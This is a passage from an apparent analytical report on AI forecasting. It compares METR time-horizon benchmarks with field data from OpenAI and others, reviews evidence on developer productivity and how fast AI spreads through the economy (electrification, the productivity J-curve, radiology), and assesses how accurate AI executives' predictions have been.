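| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 40 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | under a minute |

The two columns differ because agents do not fail at a constant rate. Tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty for AI, as GPT-5's mixed record near its horizon showed, and agents sometimes fail tasks that take a person a few seconds. For both reasons, success falls more gradually with task length than the simple model implies, so tasks must be much shorter before an agent succeeds at 80% of them. Agents can also notice and repair mistakes, which the simple model does not allow for.

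METR's own curve has a flaw in the same region, because a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten it. In its March analysis, METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 to show success on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change only added successes, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Other reasonable curves also raised the 80% horizons of recent models, in some cases to twice METR's figure. The best guess for the 80% horizon is therefore somewhere between the two columns.

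Neither column's 99% figure is a measurement. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them flawed. If 2% were flawed, even a perfect system would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero. Yet some jobs need this kind of reliability. METR says that tasks where mistakes are costly and hard to detect aren't worth automating below a 98% success rate.

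### The tasks OpenAI's researchers delegate

In November 2026 OpenAI published data on how its own researchers use AI agents, which makes it possible to compare test results with real work. Of the two- to four-hour tasks that researchers delegated, agents completed 46% unaided, up from 23% in March. OpenAI also found that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on those in METR's original set.

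A success rate of 46% on tasks of this length suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two and a half hours. METR's 27-hour horizon is about ten times as long.

Some of this difference may come from whose time is measured. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers on a few issues from METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the code, two and a half hours at OpenAI would be roughly 12 to 45 hours on METR's scale, a range that includes METR's figure of 27 hours. The two figures could then describe much the same ability, although the ratio comes from very few issues and may be different at OpenAI.

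This would not make the agents more useful to OpenAI. If the work weren't delegated to an agent, a researcher who already knows the code would do it, so the shorter figure is the relevant one for an employer.

The measure also doesn't count a task as completed without intervention if a researcher gives the agent one sentence of advice halfway through, even if the agent saved most of the time the task would have taken.

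### Naam's case against benchmark forecasts

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap is far larger than tenfold. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares field data from OpenAI and Google with horizons he derives from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. At 80% success, the derived horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's models achieve internally and 41 times as long as Google's models do. The *AI 2027* scenario implies horizons more than 110 times as long as either company's.

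The ratios are larger still for the best models available at a given date. Naam estimates that benchmark trends implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. His central estimate of OpenAI's actual horizon is about 12 minutes, a ratio of 133, and his estimate of Google's is about nine minutes, a ratio of 177. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predicted, so the gap is widening. He doesn't accuse forecasters of bad faith. He says they had no field data until recently, and that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program must be able to mark them.

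Naam's 26.7 hours was converted from another measure, and the conversion looks too generous. In May METR directly measured 3.1 hours at 80% success for a preview of Mythos, and reaching 26.7 hours by September would have taken three doublings in four months. METR's best result in November was 27 hours at *50%* success, which converts to 8.7 or 2.6 hours at 80% using the two conversions in the table. That is still 43 or 13 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, but much less than the 133 times implied by Naam's figure.

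Critics have also pointed to impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. Researchers sometimes ask for things no agent could deliver, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent must then succeed at 94% of the possible ones. If failure is equally likely at each moment, an agent with a 27-hour horizon on the possible tasks reaches that rate only on tasks of up to 2.4 hours, compared with 8.7 hours if every task were possible. If 20% or more were impossible, the agent could not have an 80% horizon at all, however much the model improved. Impossible tasks are part of real work too, but failing at them is little evidence of how capable an agent is.

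Success rates at work also depend on which tasks people delegate. Researchers may give agents the tasks that suit them, which would raise the success rate, or do the easy tasks themselves and let agents try the awkward ones, which would lower it. If researchers delegate harder work as agents improve, success rates will rise more slowly than ability does. This seems to have happened to some extent at OpenAI, which wrote in September that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. Sorting tasks by length doesn't remove the problem, because tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty.

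The field data also do not establish how fast agents are improving. If failure is equally likely at each moment, the rise in success rate from 23% to 46% since March implies that the horizon grew 1.9-fold. On METR's curve, with the slope of Opus 4.6, the same rise implies nearly sixfold growth. Doubling every 3.6 months would fall between these estimates, at about fourfold growth over the same period. Naam found slower growth, but only for the 80% horizon over four months, and that horizon is especially sensitive to impossible tasks.

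Naam also discusses the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic has not published comparable data. Naam complains that Anthropic had METR redact the most important evidence from its study of the company.

Naam is right that a benchmark time horizon is a poor guide to how long an agent can work unattended, especially at high success rates. His evidence for the size of the gap is much weaker, and it doesn't justify simply dividing METR's figures by 100.

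### A test with an employer's own work

Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard it sets for its employees, not even these two, which have the best scores on the ECI.

This result comes from one small research organisation applying its own standard, and a model that falls short of an employee can still save that employee time. But the result does show that a model can lead on a combined benchmark score and still be unable to replace the people who compile that score.

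### Causes of the gap

Automatic scoring is one cause. A program can confirm that new code produces the right output, but it usually can't check whether the code is readable, fits the rest of the project or solves the problem the customer had in mind. In follow-up work, METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result. METR also asked maintainers of software projects to review AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, and the maintainers would have rejected about half.

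Clear specifications also help agents score higher on tests. METR writes its tasks so that a newcomer can tell exactly what counts as success. At work, a manager may ask for "a better dashboard" and work out what that means only after seeing versions that fall short. METR found in its original study that agents did worse on messier tasks.

Missing context puts AI agents at a disadvantage at work. On METR's tests, neither the agent nor the person knows the project, so the comparison is fair. At work, the person remembers last month's meeting and knows which customer will complain, while the agent knows only what somebody has written down and given it access to. The person's extra knowledge makes them faster, but the agent can't use it, at least until the firm shares it.

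*Contamination* means that a test's problems or solutions were in a model's training data, so a high score may partly reflect memory. It is hard to establish. When METR removed the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over seven. Contamination could explain the drop, but Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the ones that affected the result most. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of long machine-learning problems where the goal is a faster or more accurate program, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at that kind of work. A few tasks can therefore change a horizon by hours even without contamination.

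The tests also cover few occupations. When METR's researchers applied their method outside software, they found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. In its January note, METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Even within software, the length of a task is not always a good guide to whether a model can do it. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, and found that a job's price did not predict whether the models would succeed. Price should roughly follow the hours of work involved, and METR's researcher says he still doesn't know why price and success were unrelated.

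### Robots trained in simulation

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, explains the uneven results by comparing AI agents with robots. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) describes how the company Figure taught a robot to walk. Figure rewarded a simulated robot for moving well in a virtual world and collected years' worth of practice in a few hours. When it transferred the trained model to a real robot, the robot walked without further adjustment.

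Hammering a nail is much harder to teach in simulation than walking. The floor stays still, so it is easy to simulate, whereas a hammer slips and turns in the hand. If the simulated friction is slightly wrong, the robot may learn a grip that works only in the simulation. Roboticists call this the *sim-to-real gap*. Companies can avoid it by paying people to demonstrate the task, or by deploying a robot that works badly and letting it learn, but both are slower and more expensive.

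Lee argues that mathematics and programming, like walking, can be simulated accurately. A programming language follows the same rules in training as in a finished product, and the software Lean can check proofs automatically. AI developers can therefore use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Most professional work is more like hammering, because it depends on clients, colleagues and events that nobody can simulate accurately. Lee therefore does not expect AI to cause massive disruption in other professions in 2027 or 2028.

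This account explains why AI can prove famous theorems and still design poor evaluations, and why Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics. It also creates a problem for benchmark builders. If a program can mark a test, developers can train AI on similar tasks, so scores on such tests will tend to rise faster than performance elsewhere. METR made the same point in its January note and concluded that avoiding the problem would require more realistic training tasks than AI companies build.

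Lee's prediction is less certain than his explanation. Skills that a model learns from checkable problems may carry over to other work, and the ratings for evaluation design rose within a year even though no program can grade such designs. Office agents may also learn from real use considerably faster than robots do, because AI companies already have many customers who correct their agents' work every day, while robotics companies have few machines in use to learn from.

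### Does AI make developers faster?

Test scores also leave out the time people spend working with an AI system. METR says that converting a time horizon into a gain in speed requires knowing how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing parts of the work themselves. Doubling the time horizon does not necessarily double the amount of work automated, because an agent that needs help half as often may need more help each time.

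METR's best-known experiment measured how AI affected the speed of real work. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly decided whether a developer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the experiment they still believed it had saved them 20%.

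That result is out of date as a measure of AI tools, since the models were from early 2025. The developers were also working on large projects they knew extremely well, which left little for an AI system to add. The gap between belief and measurement matters more for forecasting today, because it suggests that surveys in which workers estimate how much time AI saves them may be badly wrong, even when the workers are experts with no reason to exaggerate.

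METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI (95% interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). Newly recruited developers were about 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero effect. METR thought these figures probably understated the speedup, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they were keeping some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. Those are likely to be the tasks on which AI helps most. METR decided to redesign the experiment, since a trial that needs people to work without AI gets harder to run as they come to depend on it.

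Researchers can measure how much a newer model helps by giving everyone AI and comparing different models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used a single task and measured success by how fast the program ran, so it shows how much a newer model helps with the kind of work that AI already does best.

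## How long does a working capability take to reach ordinary use?

Electricity took about 40 years to transform factories. Four years after the release of ChatGPT, about 40% of American workers use generative AI in their jobs, but only for about 5% of working hours. Forecasters disagree by decades about how long fuller adoption will take, even when they agree about what AI systems can do.

### Where the time goes

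Suppose a new AI model can settle car insurance claims as well as a trained claims handler, and every insurer knows this the day the model is released. Someone must still build a product around it, with a way to submit photographs, a log of decisions and a limit on payments. Each insurer must then connect the product to its own records, which may be in a 30-year-old database that only two employees understand.

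Reorganising the jobs probably takes longer. If the model settles the routine claims, the handlers are left with the disputed ones and need different training and targets. New handlers used to learn on routine claims, so the insurer also needs another way to teach them.

Uncertainty about liability can also delay adoption. When the model wrongly rejects a claim, the insurer, the product's maker and the AI developer will each want one of the others to pay. The insurer may require a person to sign off on every decision until courts have settled a few cases. Regulators may also demand safety tests, and some of these are slow however good the model is. If a serious error occurs once in 10,000 claims and the insurer handles 200 a day, the first error takes 50 days to appear on average, and estimating the error rate takes far longer. In medicine, the harm from a mistake may take years to show.

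All of these delays can occur even when everyone judges the technology correctly. A firm that expected too much of it and abandoned a failed project may take even longer to adopt it.

Such barriers seem to affect who uses AI today. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares actual use with "exposure scores", which predict how much AI could help with a job. Depending on the score, exposure explains between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations. Clerical and administrative workers use AI less than the scores predict, possibly because of privacy and compliance rules. Occupations that use AI more than predicted tend to give workers a lot of autonomy.

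### Factory electrification

The best-known study of the delay between invention and ordinary use is economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer*, published in 1990, when economists were wondering why computers had not raised productivity. David pointed out that electricity had once looked just as disappointing. Inventors had a working light bulb by 1879, but at the turn of the century only 3% of homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* in Faster, Please!.

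A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners therefore stacked the factory's floors around the engine, according to the History News Network's account of David's paper. Many of the first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. Buteau writes in *New Technologies Take Time to Reach the Productivity Stats* that this brought almost no measurable gain.

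The gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own small motor. They no longer needed overhead shafts, so they could put up light, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines to follow the flow of materials. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) date the resulting acceleration in American manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War.

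AI need not take as long as electric power did. Factory owners had good reason to keep a working steam plant until it wore out, whereas a firm can rent AI by the month without demolishing anything. But firms may well repeat the sequence and adopt the new technology before they reorganize work around it. Giving every employee a chatbot and leaving their jobs unchanged is a bit like replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor and keeping the shafts that drove the machines.

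### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising work also distorts the statistics that economists use to judge a new technology. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue that a technology such as electricity or AI requires firms to invest heavily in assets that national accounts mostly miss, including new business processes and trained staff. While firms are investing, the statistics include the cost but not the assets, so measured productivity is too low. Later, the uncounted assets help produce ordinary goods, and measured productivity growth is too high.

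A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, who each make one unit of output a year. For two years, ten of them stop making products and redesign the firm's work around AI.

| Year | Workers making products | Workers redesigning the work | Measured output | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 115 | 1.15 |

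Measured productivity falls by 10% in year 1. But the ten workers were building a new process, and if it is worth as much as the output they would otherwise have produced, true output was still 100. In year 3, measured productivity jumps by 28%. This overstates the improvement, because the firm now has an extra input, the process that took 20 worker-years to build. If the use of that process is worth four units a year, inputs have risen from 100 to 104. True efficiency is then 115/104 of its original level, a gain of about 11%.

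Economists cannot look up the value of such hidden assets, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate it from share prices. If investors value a firm at much more than its buildings and equipment would cost to replace, they attribute part of the difference to unmeasured processes and skills. In the published version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) found that counting the hidden assets that accompany computer hardware and software put American productivity 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017. However, share prices also rise when investors are too optimistic, so this method could overestimate hidden assets during a stock market bubble.

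Forecasters should also be careful not to treat weak productivity figures as support for a forecast of large effects. The J-curve explains only why such figures don't refute the forecast. Better evidence would be that firms are spending a lot of staff time on reorganising work.

### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI's large economic effects to take decades. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from getting those products adopted. They accept that methods may improve suddenly, but think each later stage has its own speed limit. People have to change their habits, and firms have to reorganise. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so developers may have to learn it one industry, or even one firm, at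 a time.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence for high-stakes work is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, make an insurance claim or mistreat a child. Most of these tools apply regression, a decades-old statistical technique, to a few hand-picked variables. None uses a transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots. They think safety is a major reason, because it is hard to foresee how a complex model will fail.

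Epic, which makes software for hospital records, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting the illness from its treatment.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Agencies may use regression because complex models predict people's behaviour hardly any better, in which case they have no useful innovation to adopt. And hospitals did adopt the sepsis tool, before it had been adequately tested, although that is also a good reason for them to be slower next time.

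Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about how much people use AI is stronger. By August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours involved it. Because this use is so light, they doubt that AI has spread faster than the personal computer. Someone who bought a computer in the 1980s paid a lot for it and may have used it for hours a day, whereas a person can try a chatbot once for free and still count as a user.

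### The case for fast diffusion

People who expect faster diffusion reply that AI can help install itself. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it, but AI agents are best at programming, and connecting a model to an old claims database is a programming job. AI can also train staff, and it could make unwritten knowledge less of an obstacle by interviewing employees and writing down how they do their work.

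This would shorten some delays much more than others. In a day, AI can write the software that connects two systems, but it can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years or make a court rule on liability sooner. AI agents that do the installation also have to be reliable, and those that fail half of their longer tasks need supervision when they work on a payments system. So even if the argument is right, AI would probably spread quickly through software and marketing and slowly through medicine.

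The second reply is that uptake is already fast. According to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time personal computers took. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points, including that institutions slow diffusion, but thinks they understate AI's impact.

There is also some evidence that use spreads from one task to another. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks, and that people whose jobs include a task well suited to AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. Most of the effort may go into learning to use AI in the first place, after which workers can find new uses with little extra effort. If so, they will use AI for more of their work even if the models stop improving.

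### How many firms and workers use AI

Estimates of the share of firms using AI in 2026 range from under a fifth to nearly nine in ten, mainly because surveys count different things. The lowest figures come from the US Census Bureau, which asks a representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a rate of 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. The rate had risen to 24.6% by early October, according to the consultancy Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

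Most businesses are small, and small businesses use AI less. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculates from the same survey that use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 30% in February to 40.7% in October. Weighting firms by employment also raises the overall rate. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year and that those firms employed 32% of workers.

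Surveys that reach larger firms, or ask executives, give much higher numbers. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of the firms used AI. The figure of nearly nine in ten comes from the consulting firm McKinsey, which asked 1,719 people about their organisations. In *AI adoption in 2026*, the investor Nathan Benaich (2026) notes that 36% of them worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. He also cites data from the payments company Ramp, in which 55.9% of American businesses paid for an AI product in September.

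The Census figures are a poor guide to longer trends because the Bureau keeps changing its questions. Until November 2025 it asked firms about AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. When it asked about "any business function" instead, the rate jumped to about 18%. In October 2026, after an executive order, it began asking about "Super Intelligence", and Willison wonders whether this will affect the answers too.

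Firms have predicted their own AI use quite well. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% said they planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) reports that actual use at the end of June was in line with those plans. In the first months of 2026, between 20% and 23% expected to use it within six months, slightly below October's 24.6%.

Fewer workers use AI regularly than use it at all. Bick and colleagues found that 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026. The Harvard tracker, which uses the same survey, put the figure at 40.5% in August. Each round included roughly 3,500 workers, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, but a change in who answers the online survey might. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* that Gallup and two partner organisations found that 28% of employees use AI at least weekly.

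Heavy use is rarer still. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 9% of workers in a summer 2026 survey of 38,375 adults say AI saves them at least eight hours a week, and that this group accounts for more than half of all the hours saved. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, executives who decide how their firms will use AI spend an average of only 1.5 hours a week using it.

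No official statistic measures *redesigned work*, but indirect evidence suggests there is little of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms using AI use it in three or fewer business functions, and that 66% of users rely on it only to assist with tasks. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), which draws on Gallup polling, found that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in how they collaborate. Bick and colleagues call current adoption "widespread but shallow". Four in five occupations have adoption rates above 20%, but no task has an adoption rate above 70% among the people who do it.

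### Effects on productivity and jobs

Bick and colleagues use a simple formula that explains why impressive tools can have small effects:

productivity gain = Σ ωag

For each task, ω is its share of all work, a is the share of workers who use AI for it, and g is how much more productive AI makes them. The economy's gain is the sum of ω × a × g over all tasks. If a task makes up 2% of all work, 30% of workers use AI for it, and AI makes them 40% more productive, the economy gains 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.24%. If all of them used AI for it, the gain would be 0.8%.

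Workers' own estimates suggest that AI still saves little time overall. In the second quarter of 2026, it assisted with 6.3% of American work hours and saved 2.2% of them, or about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week averaged over all workers, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* The saving was 1.4% at the end of 2024, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, so it has grown by about half a percentage point a year. If workers turned all the saved time into output, annual productivity growth would be about half a point higher, a useful gain but hard to distinguish from normal variation. Workers may not use all the saved time that way, and METR's first trial with software developers showed that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them.

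In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives reported that AI had not changed productivity at their firms over the past three years, and more than 90% reported no change in employment. Over the next three years, they expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. But their employees in the United States expect AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

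The Census Bureau's employment figures are similar. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their total employment in the last six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and the rest reported no change (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The figures were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms are more likely to report job cuts if they use AI in more of their functions or invest more in it. After controlling for those factors, it finds no such link for giving workers AI for individual tasks. This is only a correlation, but it is what we would expect if jobs disappear when firms redesign the work.

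Surveys like these can also miss changes in hiring. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. An employer who stops recruiting graduates and keeps everyone else may well report in a survey that AI has not affected total employment.

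### What would settle the disagreement

The share of work hours is more informative than the number of users, which both sides expect to rise. That share rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. It will reach 20% around 2035 if it keeps adding about 1.5 points a year, or in 2030 if it keeps growing by a third each year. But the Harvard tracker's figure for August was only 5.3%, and if the fall is real, both dates are too early.

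It would be strong evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor if the share stayed below 10% through 2028 while AI systems kept improving, or if hospitals and courts still depended on simple statistical tools. Evidence for the fast view would include the share doubling within two years, most AI-using firms applying AI across most of their functions, or companies installing new systems in weeks instead of a year. Current data favour the fast view on how many people have started using AI, but favour Narayanan and Kapoor on how much it has changed their work.

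### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He based this conclusion about jobs on a forecast of capability. He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

AI quickly improved at reading medical images. In 2017 Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford reported that their system, CheXNet, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than the average of four radiologists. Later systems did well in clinical use. Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) ran a Swedish trial with 80,000 women in which AI helped read mammograms and decided whether one or two radiologists should look at each. Radiologists found at least as many cancers in the AI group as in the control group, with 44% less reading.

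By 2025, the US regulator had cleared over 700 AI models for radiology, but demand for radiologists had still risen. Deena Mousa reports in *Works in Progress* that American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions that year, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015.

Mousa's explanation involves most of the delays described above. Many tools detect only a few conditions, and they often do worse outside the hospitals where developers tested them. Regulators and insurers have been reluctant to accept a diagnosis that no doctor has checked. Radiologists also spend only a minority of their time reading images, 36% in one study of three hospitals, and much of the rest goes to patients, colleagues and supervision. When reading gets faster and cheaper, doctors may order more scans.

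Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His outer limit of ten years passed in 2026, and hospitals still rely on radiologists, though not because health care avoids AI. According to Kent Applied's figures, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses were using AI by early October, slightly more than the average for all businesses.

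A student who took Hinton's advice in 2016 would have missed a decade of rising pay. The next decade could be different, because a general model that reads every kind of scan and drafts the report would remove the problem of narrow tools, though liability and the rest of the job would remain obstacles. One sign of change would be regulators letting AI issue reports that no radiologist has read. Europe has allowed this in a small way since 2022, when the Lithuanian company Oxipit won certification for a system that reports on chest X-rays by itself if it finds nothing wrong.

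## How reliable are AI companies' own predictions?

Leaders of AI companies have been better at predicting what AI would be able to do than how soon people would put it to work. The evidence for this is thin, because few of their predictions have both a deadline and a clear meaning.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a public scorecard of prominent predictions. By September the site had settled five of its 11 predictions, four of them as misses. The only success was the prediction of an AI gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the misses included Hinton's forecast about radiologists. One success in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general, because the site picks the most prominent predictions and those tend to be extreme. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* covers 44 statements, but a list of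 misses can't show how often predictions come true.

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Quantity | Outcome | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Capability | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Deployment and economic effect | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
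| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Deployment | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), October 2025 | An automated research intern | September 2026 | Capability | Met | OpenAI |

### Agents that join the workforce

Altman wrote on his blog that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'", and that these agents might "materially change the output of companies". Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, gave examples such as filling in paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

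A year later, the computer scientist Cal Newport judged in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that none of this had happened. Programmers had capable agents, but people in other occupations got nothing comparable. In one of his examples, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also thought the industry had predicted too much, and suggested that this would be the decade of the agent.

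Taken literally, Altman's statement is hard to get wrong, because he said only that these things "may" happen. "The first AI agents" need not be many, and by the end of the year programmers were giving multi-step jobs to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Only the part about companies' output could really fail. Altman didn't say how much output would change or at how many companies, but few of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen AI change productivity, so most firms would fall short on any reading. "Missed" is therefore a fair verdict on that part.

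### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in 12 months. He expected programmers to still decide what the software should do. AI could already write a lot of routine code when he spoke, so his prediction was mainly about how much of the work people would hand over.

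The later deadline for Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code passed in September 2025. Keenable reports that public estimates at major companies were around 25% to 30% after that, and Alphabet put the AI-generated share of Google's new code at 50% in 2026. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, complains that the prediction "quietly became 'at Anthropic'" after the deadline. The original statement was not limited to Anthropic. Amodei may well have been right about Anthropic, but a company that makes a coding model is far from a typical employer of programmers.

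He also didn't say what counts as code. Suppose a firm's programmers write 1,000 lines of a product themselves and accept another 1,000 from AI. The AI also writes 8,000 lines of test scripts, which the programmers run once and delete. AI has written 50% of the product and 90% of all the code, and a spokesman could truthfully give either figure.

A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects more broadly to measuring the fraction of work that AI does, because having AI changes what work a company does. At the invented firm, nobody would have written those 8,000 lines by hand, so the 90% figure does not mean the programmers get ten times as much done.

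### The automated research intern

In October 2025, Altman set a target for OpenAI to build an automated research intern, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. When OpenAI announced that it had met the target on time, Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, defined it, measured its own performance and published the assessment.

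Part of OpenAI's September definition of the intern had already appeared in March, when *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described it as handling tasks that would take a person a few days. But the article called the intern "autonomous", whereas the September definition covers "well-defined research tasks under human direction". A system that people steer is easier to build than one that works alone, so the target may have become easier over those six months, or the earlier wording may have been loose.

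OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

Much of OpenAI's other evidence is about how much agents are used, which is different from what the target measures. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported the second figure as more than three days of research output. But OpenAI was counting running time, so an agent that runs for eight hours and achieves nothing still adds a full agent-workday. eWeek points out that the figure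 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI has probably met the target as it defined it. It is much less clear whether it has an intern in the ordinary sense, someone who can take a three-day task on Monday and bring it back on Wednesday. Outsiders can raise this doubt largely because OpenAI chose to publish the intervention rate.

### Salesmanship and inside knowledge

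One explanation for executives' optimism is that bold claims help AI companies raise money years before they make a profit, compete for a small number of researchers, and get politicians to take them seriously. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives the most developed version of this argument. It distinguishes ordinary hype, which is short-lived because the product soon arrives or fails to, from *deep hype*, which promises a transformation of civilisation at some undefined later date. Because nobody can check that promise now, it can keep attracting investment and attention.

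On this account, vagueness helps because investors with quite different hopes can all back "general intelligence", and its promoters can redefine it after a disappointment. The makers of a narrowly defined product such as insulin can't do that. Venture capital adds to the effect because venture capitalists need a story about distant markets to justify funding companies that have no immediate profits.

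Musk's forecasts of AGI fit this description well. According to Intelligibberish, he has predicted it within the next year for several years running. The predictions about agents, code and the research intern fit less well, because each had a deadline within a year. The paper is also theoretical. Belsunces Gonçalves analyses what leading figures have said and written but doesn't compare their predictions with what happened, so the paper shows that they had a motive to exaggerate, but not that any of them did.

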